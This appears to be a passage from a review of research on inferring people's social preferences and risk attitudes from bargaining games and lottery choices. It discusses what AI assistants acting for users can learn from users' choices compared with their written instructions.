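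This standard is questionable because the writer's prompt called for a principle about how the users treat themselves and others outside the game, and insulting people is part of how someone treats them. Among real people, tone is often useful evidence of what a person wants. The slower learning therefore shows that the writer used the users' words as evidence as well as their offers, which is a fault only if the words are irrelevant.

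### A policy or a utility function

The experiment could not show whether the assistant had recovered what the users wanted, because the users had instructions about how to behave rather than utility functions. The writer's task was to make the actor behave "exactly" as the users did, which is closer to imitation learning, with a written sentence passed from the writer to the actor.

The sentence "Always prioritize the well-being of others over your own" makes the method more flexible than plain copying. It reads like a statement of values, and an assistant could try to apply it anywhere. But it doesn't specify trade-offs, such as whether to give up $5 so that someone else gains $1. A utility function with a weight on the other player's payoff would specify them.

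With human responders, an assistant that had inferred that its user wants money would offer nearly half, to avoid rejection. One that had instead learned the policy of keeping everything would offer nothing, and its user would usually earn nothing.

Fränken and colleagues reported only the offers. They also recorded the payoffs and which offers users and the assistant accepted, but left both for later work. Responders' decisions could have shown more about what the assistant had learned.

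Later evidence suggests this is a serious omission. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, gave 17 language models personality descriptions at five levels of selfishness. Proposers chose between splitting €40 equally and keeping €32 of it. The share of equal splits fell from 91 percent at the least selfish level to 17 percent at the most selfish. Responders offered €8 accepted about 80 percent of the time whatever their description, although their written justifications changed with it. An assistant could match every offer such users make and still have no evidence about how selfish and fair users differ as responders.

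### Language models as players

Newer studies also show that a one-line instruction does not always produce the behavior it describes. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) ran 2,700 games between models told to be greedy, fair or selfless. A proposer whose offer was rejected could try again, for up to five rounds. Greedy proposers chose a strategy labeled greedy in 896 of 899 opening moves, but they ended up with 60 to 64 percent of the money on average, when the researchers had expected at least 70 percent.

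Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative softens how they play such roles. Bargaining over several rounds may also explain part of the gap. These players were far less extreme than the selfish users in Social Contract AI, who offered nothing, so the players' instructions would be harder to infer from their offers.

Models with no assigned personality differ greatly in how much they offer. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models with stakes from $10 to $10,000. Average offers ranged from 7.5 percent for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 percent for the small Llama 3.2. The larger Llama 3.3 offered about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20 percent when it advised a person. GPT-4's tendency to start near an equal split is therefore not typical of language models, and an assistant built on another model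 might default to very different behavior in unfamiliar situations.

Many models also fail to take the risk of rejection into account. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models' offers in the ultimatum game with their gifts in the dictator game. Only five models offered more when the other player could refuse. The other five, including GPT-4, gave more as dictators. Seven models, including some that were already more generous than people, raised their offers when the prompt included a sentence telling them to decide as a human would. A simulated user's offer can thus depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the preference it is supposed to express.

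A preference measured in one setting may not predict the same model's behavior in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* reports that preferences estimated from models' answers in a separate elicitation task underestimated how much money the models would earn for themselves in games. This held for every model and game in the study, even in the final round, when the models had no later moves to plan for.

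### Later tests of learning norms and modeling opponents

No published study appears to have repeated the Social Contract AI experiment, either with newer models or with less predictable users. The closest successor, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is a harder test of the same ability. It placed a language model in a simulated community, such as a café, with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. The norm might forbid one of the exits or require people to queue in a zigzag. The model had 200 steps to learn the norm by watching others and seeing who was publicly penalized. As in Social Contract AI, it wrote down what it had learned and then acted on that text.

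The table shows how often each player completed its task without breaking the norm, in the layout where it had learned and in a new one.

| Player | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm once it knew it, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. What the models did learn carried over well to new layouts. This is more encouraging than the medicine result, but a new good to divide might be a reason to think the norm has changed, which a new floor plan is not.

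The models learned mostly from their own penalties, less from other people's, and almost nothing from watching others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly inferred that everyone had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this rule 173 times without a penalty, and dropped the rule only after being penalized itself. Social Contract AI's writer learned readily from watching, but there each offer showed the users' policy almost completely, whereas one permitted step in Li and colleagues' communities is compatible with many norms. *SCENE* (2026) takes a similar approach to group chats, where a model must learn a norm partly from how others react to its mistakes.

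Bargaining assistants also need to infer what the other side wants or will do. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in repeated hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs they could read exactly. When they gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's current beliefs, it chose the best action in 96.3 percent of 54 decisions, compared with 66.7 percent without them. Asking it to write down its own estimate of those beliefs first did not reliably improve its predictions. The model was much better at using its opponent's beliefs than at inferring them from past moves.

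In longer negotiations, using the information is difficult too. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms such as price, warranty and delivery date. Some models received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Their reasoning showed that they understood the list early and accurately, but they often made concessions without asking for enough in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer got a better deal than usual and the seller a worse one. A negotiator has to turn knowledge of the other side into a series of trades, whereas in hide-and-seek, knowing what the opponent expects leads directly to the best move.

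*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) makes explicit the Bayesian calculation that Social Contract AI left implicit. It describes a negotiator that applies Bayes' rule to its opponent's offers, with a language model adding evidence from what the opponent writes. Its user model assumes that negotiators start with high demands and gradually lower them. Researchers can inspect and replace that assumption, but not whatever assumptions GPT-4 used when it turned game records into a sentence. An opponent who refuses to concede as a tactic would still mislead the negotiator.

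## Why a bargaining offer does not reveal its motive, and which data do

A proposer may offer an equal split because they like equal splits or because they fear rejection, and scoring only the offers, as the Social Contract AI test did, cannot distinguish these motives. The general impossibility theorems apply when an assistant doesn't know how its user's preferences lead to choices. In bargaining, an assistant may be unable to infer what its user wants even if it knows that the user always picks the option they expect to be best, because it doesn't know what the user expects the other player to do.

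Suppose Maya and Jonas can each offer $1, $3 or $5 out of $10. Maya cares only about money and thinks responders often reject low offers. Jonas thinks responders accept any offer, but his β is 0.6, so each dollar by which he is ahead bothers him as much as losing 60 cents.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance, according to Maya | Maya's expected utility | Jonas's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | 9 − 0.6 × 8 = 4.2 |
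| $3 | 50% | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 | 7 − 0.6 × 4 = 4.6 |
| $5 | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Both offer $5. If they were noisily rational, an assistant might eventually notice a difference, because Jonas values the $3 offer almost as much as the $5 one and would make it by mistake more often than the other person would. But a third person might care only about money and expect responders to accept $1 about 47 percent of the time, $3 about 66 percent of the time, and $5 always. This person's expected utilities are 4.2, 4.6 and 5, the same as Jonas's, so Jonas and the third person would make each offer equally often, however long the assistant watched.

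The economist Charles Manski drew attention to this problem in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* (2002). *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) illustrates it with six types of proposer, each with one of two goals and one of three beliefs. The table shows what each type would offer out of $10 if any amount were possible. "Fair" proposers here try to maximize the product of the two payoffs.

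| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Offer if selfish | Offer if fair |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for $0 to 100% for $5 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $10 | $5.00 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types offer an equal split. Experimenters had often taken such offers as evidence that many people prefer fairness.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs are correct. Manski finds this implausible in general, because people predicting an outcome have the same difficulties with limited data as economists do. Someone who has played the ultimatum game twice, for example, has little idea how often responders reject $3.

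Offers still carry some information without this assumption. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* proposes a method that can set limits on how common each type of person is, but generally can't determine the exact share. Suppose 100 proposers each have either Maya's preferences or Jonas's, with unknown beliefs, and 40 of them offer less than $5. Someone with Jonas's preferences would do this only if they thought responders were more likely to accept a lower offer. If we rule out that strange belief, at least 40 of the proposers care only about money, and all 100 might.

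### What a mistaken motive costs

Suppose Maya's assistant sees her offer $5 many times and concludes that she has a β of 0.6. It then bargains for her against a program that it knows will accept any offer. The assistant offers $5 and Maya receives $5, but she would have wanted it to offer $1 and keep $9 for her.

The opposite mistake harms Jonas less. If his assistant infers that he cares only about money, it offers $1 and keeps $9 for him. His utility is then 4.2, compared with 5 for an equal split. The other player loses more, receiving $1 instead of $5.

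The confusion would do no harm if responders always behaved as Maya expects, since $5 is then the best offer for both users. It matters if her beliefs are wrong. If responders actually accept $3 nine times out of ten, offering $3 would earn Maya 0.9 × 7 = $6.30 on average, so an assistant that understood her motive could earn her more than she earns on her own. Jonas would still prefer to offer $5, because a $3 offer would be worth only 0.9 × 4.6 = 4.14 to him.

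### Choices that do not depend on what others will do

The simplest remedy is to watch the user in a dictator game. With the same three options, Maya would give $1 and Jonas $5.

Responders' choices are also easier to interpret than proposers' choices. Castillo, Cross and Freer, in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, point out that responders face no uncertainty, since they know the outcome of accepting and of rejecting. But in most ultimatum games responders are offered half or less, so their answers reveal α, how much they mind being behind. An assistant that makes offers for a user also needs to know β, how much the user minds being ahead.

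Castillo and colleagues also tested how well proposers' choices can be explained without assuming that their beliefs are correct. They assumed only that people like changes that raise both payoffs, as long as their own payoff rises at least as much as the other player's, and that proposers expect responders to feel the same way. Some combination of such preferences and beliefs could fully explain the offers of 69 of the 83 participants, and nearly explain those of nine more. This suggests that most proposers choose consistently, but it doesn't reveal their motives, since Maya and Jonas would both pass the test.

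Dictator games with a fixed sum are also ambiguous. A player who is ahead and gives away $1 raises the other player's payoff by $1 and narrows the gap by $2. As long as they keep at least half, a player who dislikes each dollar of the gap as much as losing 30 cents (a β of 0.3) therefore makes the same choices as one who values each dollar the other player receives at 60 cents. To separate a dislike of inequality from altruism, an assistant needs choices in which the total varies, such as one between $3 for each player and $3 for the user with $5 for the other player. An altruist picks the larger total, while someone who only dislikes inequality picks the equal payoffs.

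*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) used such choices to study how people infer one another's preferences. In the first experiment, 83 students watched computer characters choose between two pairs of payoffs, then predicted the characters' later choices. The table shows whether three of the characters would take an option, given how it changes each player's payoff compared with the alternative. The utilitarian character wants the largest combined payoff, and the competitive one wants to do as well as possible relative to the other player.

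| Change for the character | Change for the other player | Utilitarian | Selfish | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| +2 | +4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| +2 | −4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −2 | +4 | Yes | No | No |
| −2 | −4 | No | No | Yes |

All three characters make the same choice in the first row, so you can't tell from it which character is choosing. Each of the last two rows is enough to identify one of them.

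In the second experiment, 73 students played each other in groups. Each of the four payoffs in a decision varied randomly from 1 to 5, giving 625 possible decisions. In some rounds the students chose, and in others they privately predicted another student's choice. Stanley and colleagues kept these rounds separate because a choice can reflect both what a person values and what they believe about the other player, while a private prediction reflects only their beliefs.

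The researchers compared 476 utility functions with different combinations of features such as altruism, envy, guilt and reference points. The best one had seven parameters and, unlike the Fehr–Schmidt formula, separated altruism from reactions to inequality. On average, participants valued their own payoff about three times as much as the other player's. About 27 percent had a negative altruism weight, meaning they preferred the other player to get less.

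That last figure may be too high for decisions with real consequences. The students had only eight seconds to respond, and they earned course credit rather than money, so a player who was hurt lost nothing outside the game. To save computing time, the researchers also compared the functions using a simplified model in which people don't update their beliefs, so a different function could best describe how people learn about each other.

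### Asking users what they expect

An assistant can also ask users how likely they think the other side is to accept each offer. Their answers affect what it can infer from an offer. The table shows what a $5 offer implies about β for a proposer who makes no mistakes.

| Expected chance that the responder accepts $1, $3 and $5 | What offering $5 implies |
|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 100% | Nothing about β |
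| 60%, 90%, 100% | β is at least 0.36 |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | β is at least 0.5 |

Jonas's answer rules out fear of rejection as the reason for his offer, so he must dislike being ahead. Maya's answer shows that, with her beliefs, $5 is the best offer whether or not she cares about fairness, so the offer doesn't reveal her motive. Her assistant would need other evidence, such as what she would give if the other player couldn't refuse.

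Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population using Experimental Decisions*, tested this approach on a representative sample of the Dutch population. They randomly assigned members of an internet panel to an ultimatum game or a dictator game over €10. The analysis included 377 proposers and 335 responders from the ultimatum game, and 260 dictators.

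Proposers could give €0, €1.50, €3, €4.50, €5.50, €7, €8.50 or €10. The researchers left out the equal split so that proposers had to offer either more or less than half. Responders decided in advance whether they would accept each of the eight offers. After proposers in the ultimatum game had chosen, the researchers asked them how many people out of 100 would accept each offer.

Only about 5 percent of responders accepted the lowest offer and over 90 percent accepted offers near an equal split, but just over 55 percent accepted an offer of the whole €10. About 43 percent rejected both very low and very generous offers. The Fehr–Schmidt formula cannot explain rejections of very generous offers. Many proposers expected such rejections, but on average their beliefs about acceptance rates differed substantially from the real ones.

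Bellemare and colleagues then estimated two versions of a noisily rational model in which preferences varied from person to person. One version used proposers' reported beliefs, corrected for the wording of the questions. The other assumed that every proposer knew the real acceptance rates. Both versions fitted the offers of older proposers about equally well. For proposers under 35, the version that assumed correct beliefs overpredicted the share of €1.50 offers by nearly 11 percentage points and predicted too few offers near an equal split.

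The dictator game was a stricter test because the researchers had not used the dictators' choices to fit either version. To predict those choices, they took the preferences estimated from the ultimatum game and set the chance of acceptance to 100 percent. The version with reported beliefs correctly predicted that €4.50 would be the most common gift, though it underestimated how many dictators would give that amount. The version with assumed beliefs predicted that 67 percent of dictators would give nothing and that almost nobody would give €4.50.

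A likely explanation is that the second version misclassified many people like Jonas as people like Maya. It attributed their generous offers to fear of rejection, so it predicted that the generosity would disappear once nobody could reject an offer.

The first version's estimates suggest that both types are common. Young, highly educated people tended to make fair offers because they expected responders to reject low ones, while older and less educated people tended to make them because they disliked inequality. Most earlier estimates came from students, so an assistant that used those estimates as its prior would probably underestimate how much other users care about fairness.

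Proposers' reported beliefs about responders can also be biased. Bellemare and colleagues asked some proposers how many people would accept each offer and others how many would reject it. Those asked about acceptance gave lower acceptance rates than the other group's answers implied, except for offers near an equal split, where the difference was small. The researchers corrected for this by assuming that the two wordings bias answers by equal amounts in opposite directions, but their data could not confirm this. Because the questions came after the offers, some proposers may also have given answers that justified their offers.

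Proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance also tended to be less bothered by earning less than the responder. An assistant that treats optimism and preferences as independent could therefore mistake the effect of one for that of the other. Bellemare and colleagues avoided this mistake by estimating both together, which requires data from many people.

### Watching one person in several groups

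Another way to separate self-interest from altruism is to observe the same person with different partners. Suppose a chef named Ines can fetch an onion or take a break. When she works with Ben, her choices show that fetching the onion is better for her by 3 units of utility. She may enjoy fetching onions, or she may do it because it helps Ben. If fetching the onion is worth 4 to Ben, all that the assistant can conclude is:

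own enjoyment + altruism × 4 = 3

This equation holds if Ines's enjoyment is 3 and her altruism is 0, but also if her enjoyment is 1 and her altruism is 0.5. Now suppose Ines works with Clara, who doesn't need the onion, and fetching it is better for Ines by only 1. Because Clara doesn't benefit, Ines's enjoyment must be 1, and the equation then gives an altruism of 0.5.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a person's reward is what they want for themselves, plus their altruism level multiplied by the average of what the others in the group get. A level of zero means the person is selfish, and a negative level means they want others to do badly. The assistant doesn't need to know what Ben and Clara want, because it infers everyone's rewards together.

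The theorem says that unlimited observations reveal each person's altruism level exactly, and their own rewards up to an added constant, under these conditions:

- The assistant sees each person in at least two groups. One extra person is enough to arrange this, since three people can form three different pairs.
- The groups behave differently enough that each person's actions have sufficiently different consequences in each one.
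- Everyone is noisily rational with the same known precision, and responds to how the others really behave.
- Everyone knows what the others want, and is equally altruistic toward all of them.
- What a person wants for themselves depends only on the situation and their own action.

If the groups don't differ enough, the theorem's guarantee fails. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge this condition is hard to check in practice and suggest using as many different groups as are available.

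The third condition matters most for bargaining, because it assumes that people's beliefs about each other are correct. Watching Maya bargain with several partners would not reveal her motive if she wrongly expected all of them to reject $3. The theorem therefore shows how to distinguish two motives, but it does not solve Manski's problem of distinguishing motives from mistaken beliefs.

A model that meets the third condition is called a quantal response equilibrium. A good fit to the data is weak evidence that people behave this way, because without further assumptions about the noise in people's choices, such a model can explain any pattern of behavior in any game where players choose once, at the same time (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007, *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*). Villin and Dimitrakakis assume a specific form of noise in their theorem, so their conclusions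 depend on that form being right.

They also developed a practical method that allows for people deviating somewhat from equilibrium. They tested it on randomly generated games and on a simulated kitchen where two of three chefs work each shift. The chefs were all selfish or slightly hostile to each other. The table shows the method's errors on a scale where random guessing would score 1. The method used the same total amount of data in both columns.

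| Quantity inferred | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, random games | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Altruism, kitchen | 0.008 | 0.076 |
| Chefs' own rewards, kitchen | 0.016 | 0.225 |

Observing several groups greatly reduced the errors. Another method did well with only one group in the random games, with an altruism error of 0.059, so a single group can sometimes give good estimates when the user model and the prior are good.

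The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI partner and set its altruism level themselves. A more altruistic partner using rewards inferred from several groups helped the remaining chef about as much as one that knew the true rewards. When the partner used rewards from a competing method that learned from one group, raising its altruism didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse. An assistant with the right level of altruism can therefore still harm someone if it is wrong about what they want. All of these chefs were programs, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with people.

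### Learning enough to act well

An assistant may not need to know someone's exact rewards, which can be hard to recover from behavior even in simple games. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and describes the payoffs with a set of unknown weights. If each player has three actions, their behavior provides 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 equations, so an observer can recover at most four weights, and only if no equation is redundant. The full payoff table for this game has nine entries. The ultimatum game, however, is not zero-sum, because a rejection costs both players money.

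In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (October 2026), Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi set a more modest goal. In their games, a leader commits to a plan, and a noisily rational follower sees the plan and responds. The leader only needs to estimate the follower's rewards well enough to choose a good plan. The measure of success is how much less the leader earns with the chosen plan than with the best one.

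Even this may be impossible if the leader never changes its plan. Suppose a ranger guards the northern part of a park half the time, and a poacher decides whether to go there or stay home. The table describes two possible poachers. Staying home is worth zero to both.

| Value to the poacher of going north | Poacher A | Poacher B |
|---|---|---|
| When the ranger is away | 4 | 10 |
| When the ranger is there | 0 | −6 |
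| On average, if the ranger is there half of the time | 2 | 2 |
| On average, if the ranger is there three quarters of the time | 1 | −2 |

When the ranger spends half the time guarding the north, the two poachers behave identically. If the ranger is there more often, poacher A still goes out but poacher B stays home. A ranger who never guards the north more often can't know whether doing so would keep the poacher home. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no single plan is enough, even with unlimited observations.

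In their solution, the leader deliberately varies its plan, first trying a range of plans to get a rough estimate of the follower's rewards. In each later round, it chooses the plan whose response should be most informative given the current estimate, then updates the estimate. After the initial phase, the loss from choosing the wrong plan shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds roughly halve it. In the hardest games, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that started with access to the players' equilibrium behavior.

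The same idea applies to an assistant that makes offers in repeated ultimatum games. If it always offers $2, it learns little about how the responder would react to $3 or $4, so it should sometimes try those offers. Like the follower, the responder knows what the other side has done before deciding, so guesses about the other side's actions don't obscure the responder's motives. But the method assumes that followers respond to each plan without trying to influence later ones. A responder who rejects $2 to get better offers later would mislead the assistant.

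### A computer player that learned from human bargaining

In *Learning Social Preferences in Games* (Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2004), a computer player used inferred social preferences to bargain successfully with people. The study used a board game in which players need tiles of particular colors to reach a goal. One player proposes a trade of tiles, and the other accepts or rejects it. As in the ultimatum game, there is only one offer, but after a rejection both players keep the tiles they started with.

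The researchers recorded 192 games between 32 people and used them to build a model that predicts whether a responder will accept an offer. The model estimated the chance of acceptance from four measures: how much the responder gains, how much both players gain together, how far ahead the responder finishes, and how much more the responder gains than the proposer. It sorted people into two types, with different weights on these measures. The computer then offered the trade with the highest expected score for itself, given the chance of rejection.

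This approach avoids Manski's problem because it learns only from responders, who know what they will get. It doesn't require an explanation of why human proposers make their offers, and the computer uses real decisions to estimate how likely an offer is to be accepted.

Ten new people then played against the computer, two other programs and each other. One of the other programs, the equilibrium program, asked for as much as possible without leaving the responder worse off than before the trade. The other, the Nash bargaining program, maximized the product of the players' utilities, following a standard theory of reasonable compromise. Each type of proposer played the same 21 games.

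| Proposer | Total score | Accepted | Rejected | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned social preferences | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Equilibrium | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The computer earned more than the human proposers partly because it made an offer in every game, while people made none in four games. In one game, the players would have scored 75 and 150 without a trade. The equilibrium program proposed a trade that would have given it 180 points and the responder 155, and the responder refused. The learned model proposed 170 points each, and the responder accepted. When it was far behind, the learned model also proposed trades that would lower the responder's score, such as one that raised its own score from 45 to 70 and reduced the responder's from 170 to 150. People consistently accepted these trades.

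The test was small, and the computer's lead over human proposers was only weakly significant. The learned weights are also an unreliable description of people's motives. The players' joint gain plus the responder's advantage in gains equals twice the responder's own gain, so any two of these three measures determine the third, and many different sets of weights would predict the same decisions. This didn't hurt the computer, which only had to predict whether people would accept, but an assistant acting on those people's behalf would need to know their actual motives.

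Gal and colleagues led participants to believe that every proposer was human, because they expected people to behave differently if they knew they were playing a computer.

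## Tests with real people

Researchers don't know a real person's preferences in advance, so they can only check whether an assistant predicts the person's later choices or whether the person is satisfied with what it does.

### Choices compared with written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by making choices. Their subjects were adults in the United States who chose between lotteries, each a set of possible payments with a probability for each. The experiment had four steps:

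1. Each subject chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs.
2. They wrote instructions for an AI that would later choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their own choices and had to spend at least a minute on this step.
3. They decided whether an assistant acting for them should receive their choices or their instructions.
4. They made their own choices from 13 new pairs.

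The researchers gave the first 13 choices to one assistant and the written instructions to another. Both assistants, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then predicted the new choices. Subjects had a reason to write useful instructions because an assistant's decision could determine their bonus. They did not know that the researchers would compare their new choices with the predictions, so they had no reason to make the two match. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang left out six whose instructions contained no useful information and 23 who had pasted in text. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for the other 267.

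| Questions | Assistant given choices | Assistant given instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 easy ones, where one lottery is clearly better | 99% | 95% |
| 5 hard ones, with no obvious answer | 69% | 66% |
| 6 that test for Allais-type patterns (explained below) | 70% | 66% |
| All 13 | 74% | 71% |

An assistant that knew nothing about the subject was right 65 percent of the time. One that saw two of the subject's choices on hard or Allais-type questions did as well as one given the written instructions. Two choices on easy questions raised accuracy only to 68 percent, probably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

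Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model to each subject's choices. The model represents a person's attitude to risk with a single number and assumes noisy rationality. It correctly predicted 75 percent of the new choices, and Claude predicted 74 percent, which was not a significant difference. Claude therefore used the earlier choices about as well as a model designed for the purpose.

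### How much a three-point gap supports

The gap is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. On average, the assistant given choices correctly predicted about 9.6 of the 13 new decisions, and the one given instructions about 9.2. They disagreed on 25 percent of questions. Each question has only two answers, so one assistant was right in every disagreement. Given the three-percentage-point gap in accuracy, it was the assistant given choices about 56 percent of the time.

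The gap also reflects how people write. When Claude saw a subject's 13 choices and wrote the instructions, an assistant following them reached 73 percent, about as good as an assistant given the choices directly. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own. So written instructions can convey these preferences, but most people didn't write ones that did so as well in a short exercise. People who spent longer, or answered follow-up questions, might close the gap.

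The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones. An instruction such as "never risk ending up with nothing" might carry over to buying insurance better than 13 lottery choices would, but the experiment did not test this.

The choices were the better guide for 46 percent of subjects and the instructions for 28 percent, with ties for the rest. Much of this variation could be luck, because the two assistants disagreed on only about three questions per person. If the chance of a disagreement were 25 percent on every question, and the choices were right in 56 percent of disagreements for everyone, the choices would be the better guide for about 47 percent of people and the instructions for 31 percent, which is close to what Ellis and Huang found.

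Luck also complicates the finding that subjects often picked the worse assistant. Leaving out ties, 56 percent picked the better one, which is not significantly more than half. If a few questions decided which assistant did better, nobody could have predicted the result. Subjects' beliefs are stronger evidence that people misjudge the two methods. Those who picked the assistant based on their instructions expected it to do better, but on average the one based on their choices did better for this group too. Those who picked the assistant based on their choices greatly overestimated its advantage.

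The main results were similar when the researchers replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But when the models received both kinds of information and these conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 percent. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference reflects how the companies train their models, though they did not test that explanation. Claude's reliance on the instructions made it slightly worse at predicting choices.

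People can also be wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make 750 comparisons between situations in which an AI might offer to draft something. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it did not predict their choices at all. The effort of writing the text mattered most. Predictions based on what participants said were right 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for predictions based on their choices. Asking works better for some questions than for others. In the ultimatum game, proposers' reports of what they expected responders to do helped explain their offers.

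### Allais-type patterns

Expected utility theory holds that people multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and choose the lottery with the highest total. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that break this rule. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2023) repeats his example, in which a person prefers 100 million francs for certain to a 98 percent chance of 500 million, but prefers a 0.98 percent chance of 500 million to a 1 percent chance of 100 million.

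If getting nothing has a utility of zero, these preferences require:

u(100 million) > 0.98 × u(500 million)

0.0098 × u(500 million) > 0.01 × u(100 million)

Multiplying the second line by 100 gives the opposite of the first, so no utility function fits both. This reversal is called the common ratio effect because the chances of winning in the second pair are those in the first divided by the same number.

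The common consequence effect is a similar reversal that occurs when an outcome shared by two lotteries changes. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of $30, a 20 percent chance of $45 and a 5 percent chance of nothing. Both options include a 75 percent chance of $30. If that shared part pays nothing instead, the choice is between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45. Under expected utility theory the person should still prefer the $30 option, but many people switch.

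Ellis and Huang counted how often each subject showed either effect or its reverse in the first 13 choices, up to four times. A quarter of subjects never did. The table gives the accuracy implied by their statistical model.

| Allais-type patterns | Assistant given choices | Assistant given instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 77% |
| 2 | 73% | 69% |
| 4 | 68% | 61% |

Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more of these patterns have more complicated preferences. For example, such a person may treat small probabilities in an unusual way that affects their choices but is hard to put into words.

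Alternatively, these subjects may just choose less consistently. Someone with ordinary preferences who picks the wrong lottery one time in five would give conflicting answers to a pair of matched questions 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 900 people valued lotteries as well as choosing between them. The paper found no systematic preference behind the common ratio effect, and showed that noise can produce the effect in people who have no such preference.

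Noise would explain why both assistants did worse with these subjects. It doesn't directly explain why performance fell more with the instructions, but people who chose carelessly may also have written careless instructions. Noise is also consistent with the economic model's performance. That model can treat Allais-type patterns only as errors, yet it predicted choices about as well as a model that allows for them.

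### Predicting a choice and serving an interest

An assistant that predicted all 13 choices would also reproduce the subject's mistakes. If someone makes two choices that show the common ratio effect, and would regret one of them after seeing that they conflict, an assistant that predicts both perfectly serves that person badly. Researchers disagree about whether people see such choices as mistakes.

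In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get A rather than C. About 85 percent wanted such rules, while about 10 percent wanted the opposite rules, which were designed to be unappealing. Many then chose between lotteries in ways that broke the rules they had endorsed. When the researchers pointed out a conflict, people changed their lottery choices in 47 percent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third.

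Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached a different conclusion with a modified design. They dropped the unappealing rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better, and let everyone revise their answers. About 70 percent of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional. But they had picked lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret, so the share may be lower for other choices.

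Little evidence supports treating Allais-type choices as errors. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and repeated part of it with 451 people. They found no evidence that people regard violations of the independence rule, such as the common ratio effect, as mistakes. They also suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

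An assistant therefore can't assume that a user's inconsistent choices are mistakes, or that they are deliberate. It could show the user both choices and ask which one they stand by. That would serve the user better, even if the assistant scored lower at predicting what they would have done alone.

### Learning how much people share

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much people care about another player in a cooking game. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino group to share more.

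Each player cooks onion soup in their own kitchen and earns 10 points per soup, but one player has to walk much farther to get onions. The player in the easier kitchen can leave an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but this takes time away from their own cooking. Participants didn't know that the other player was a computer program. In the first of three one-minute rounds, when participants had the easier kitchen, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

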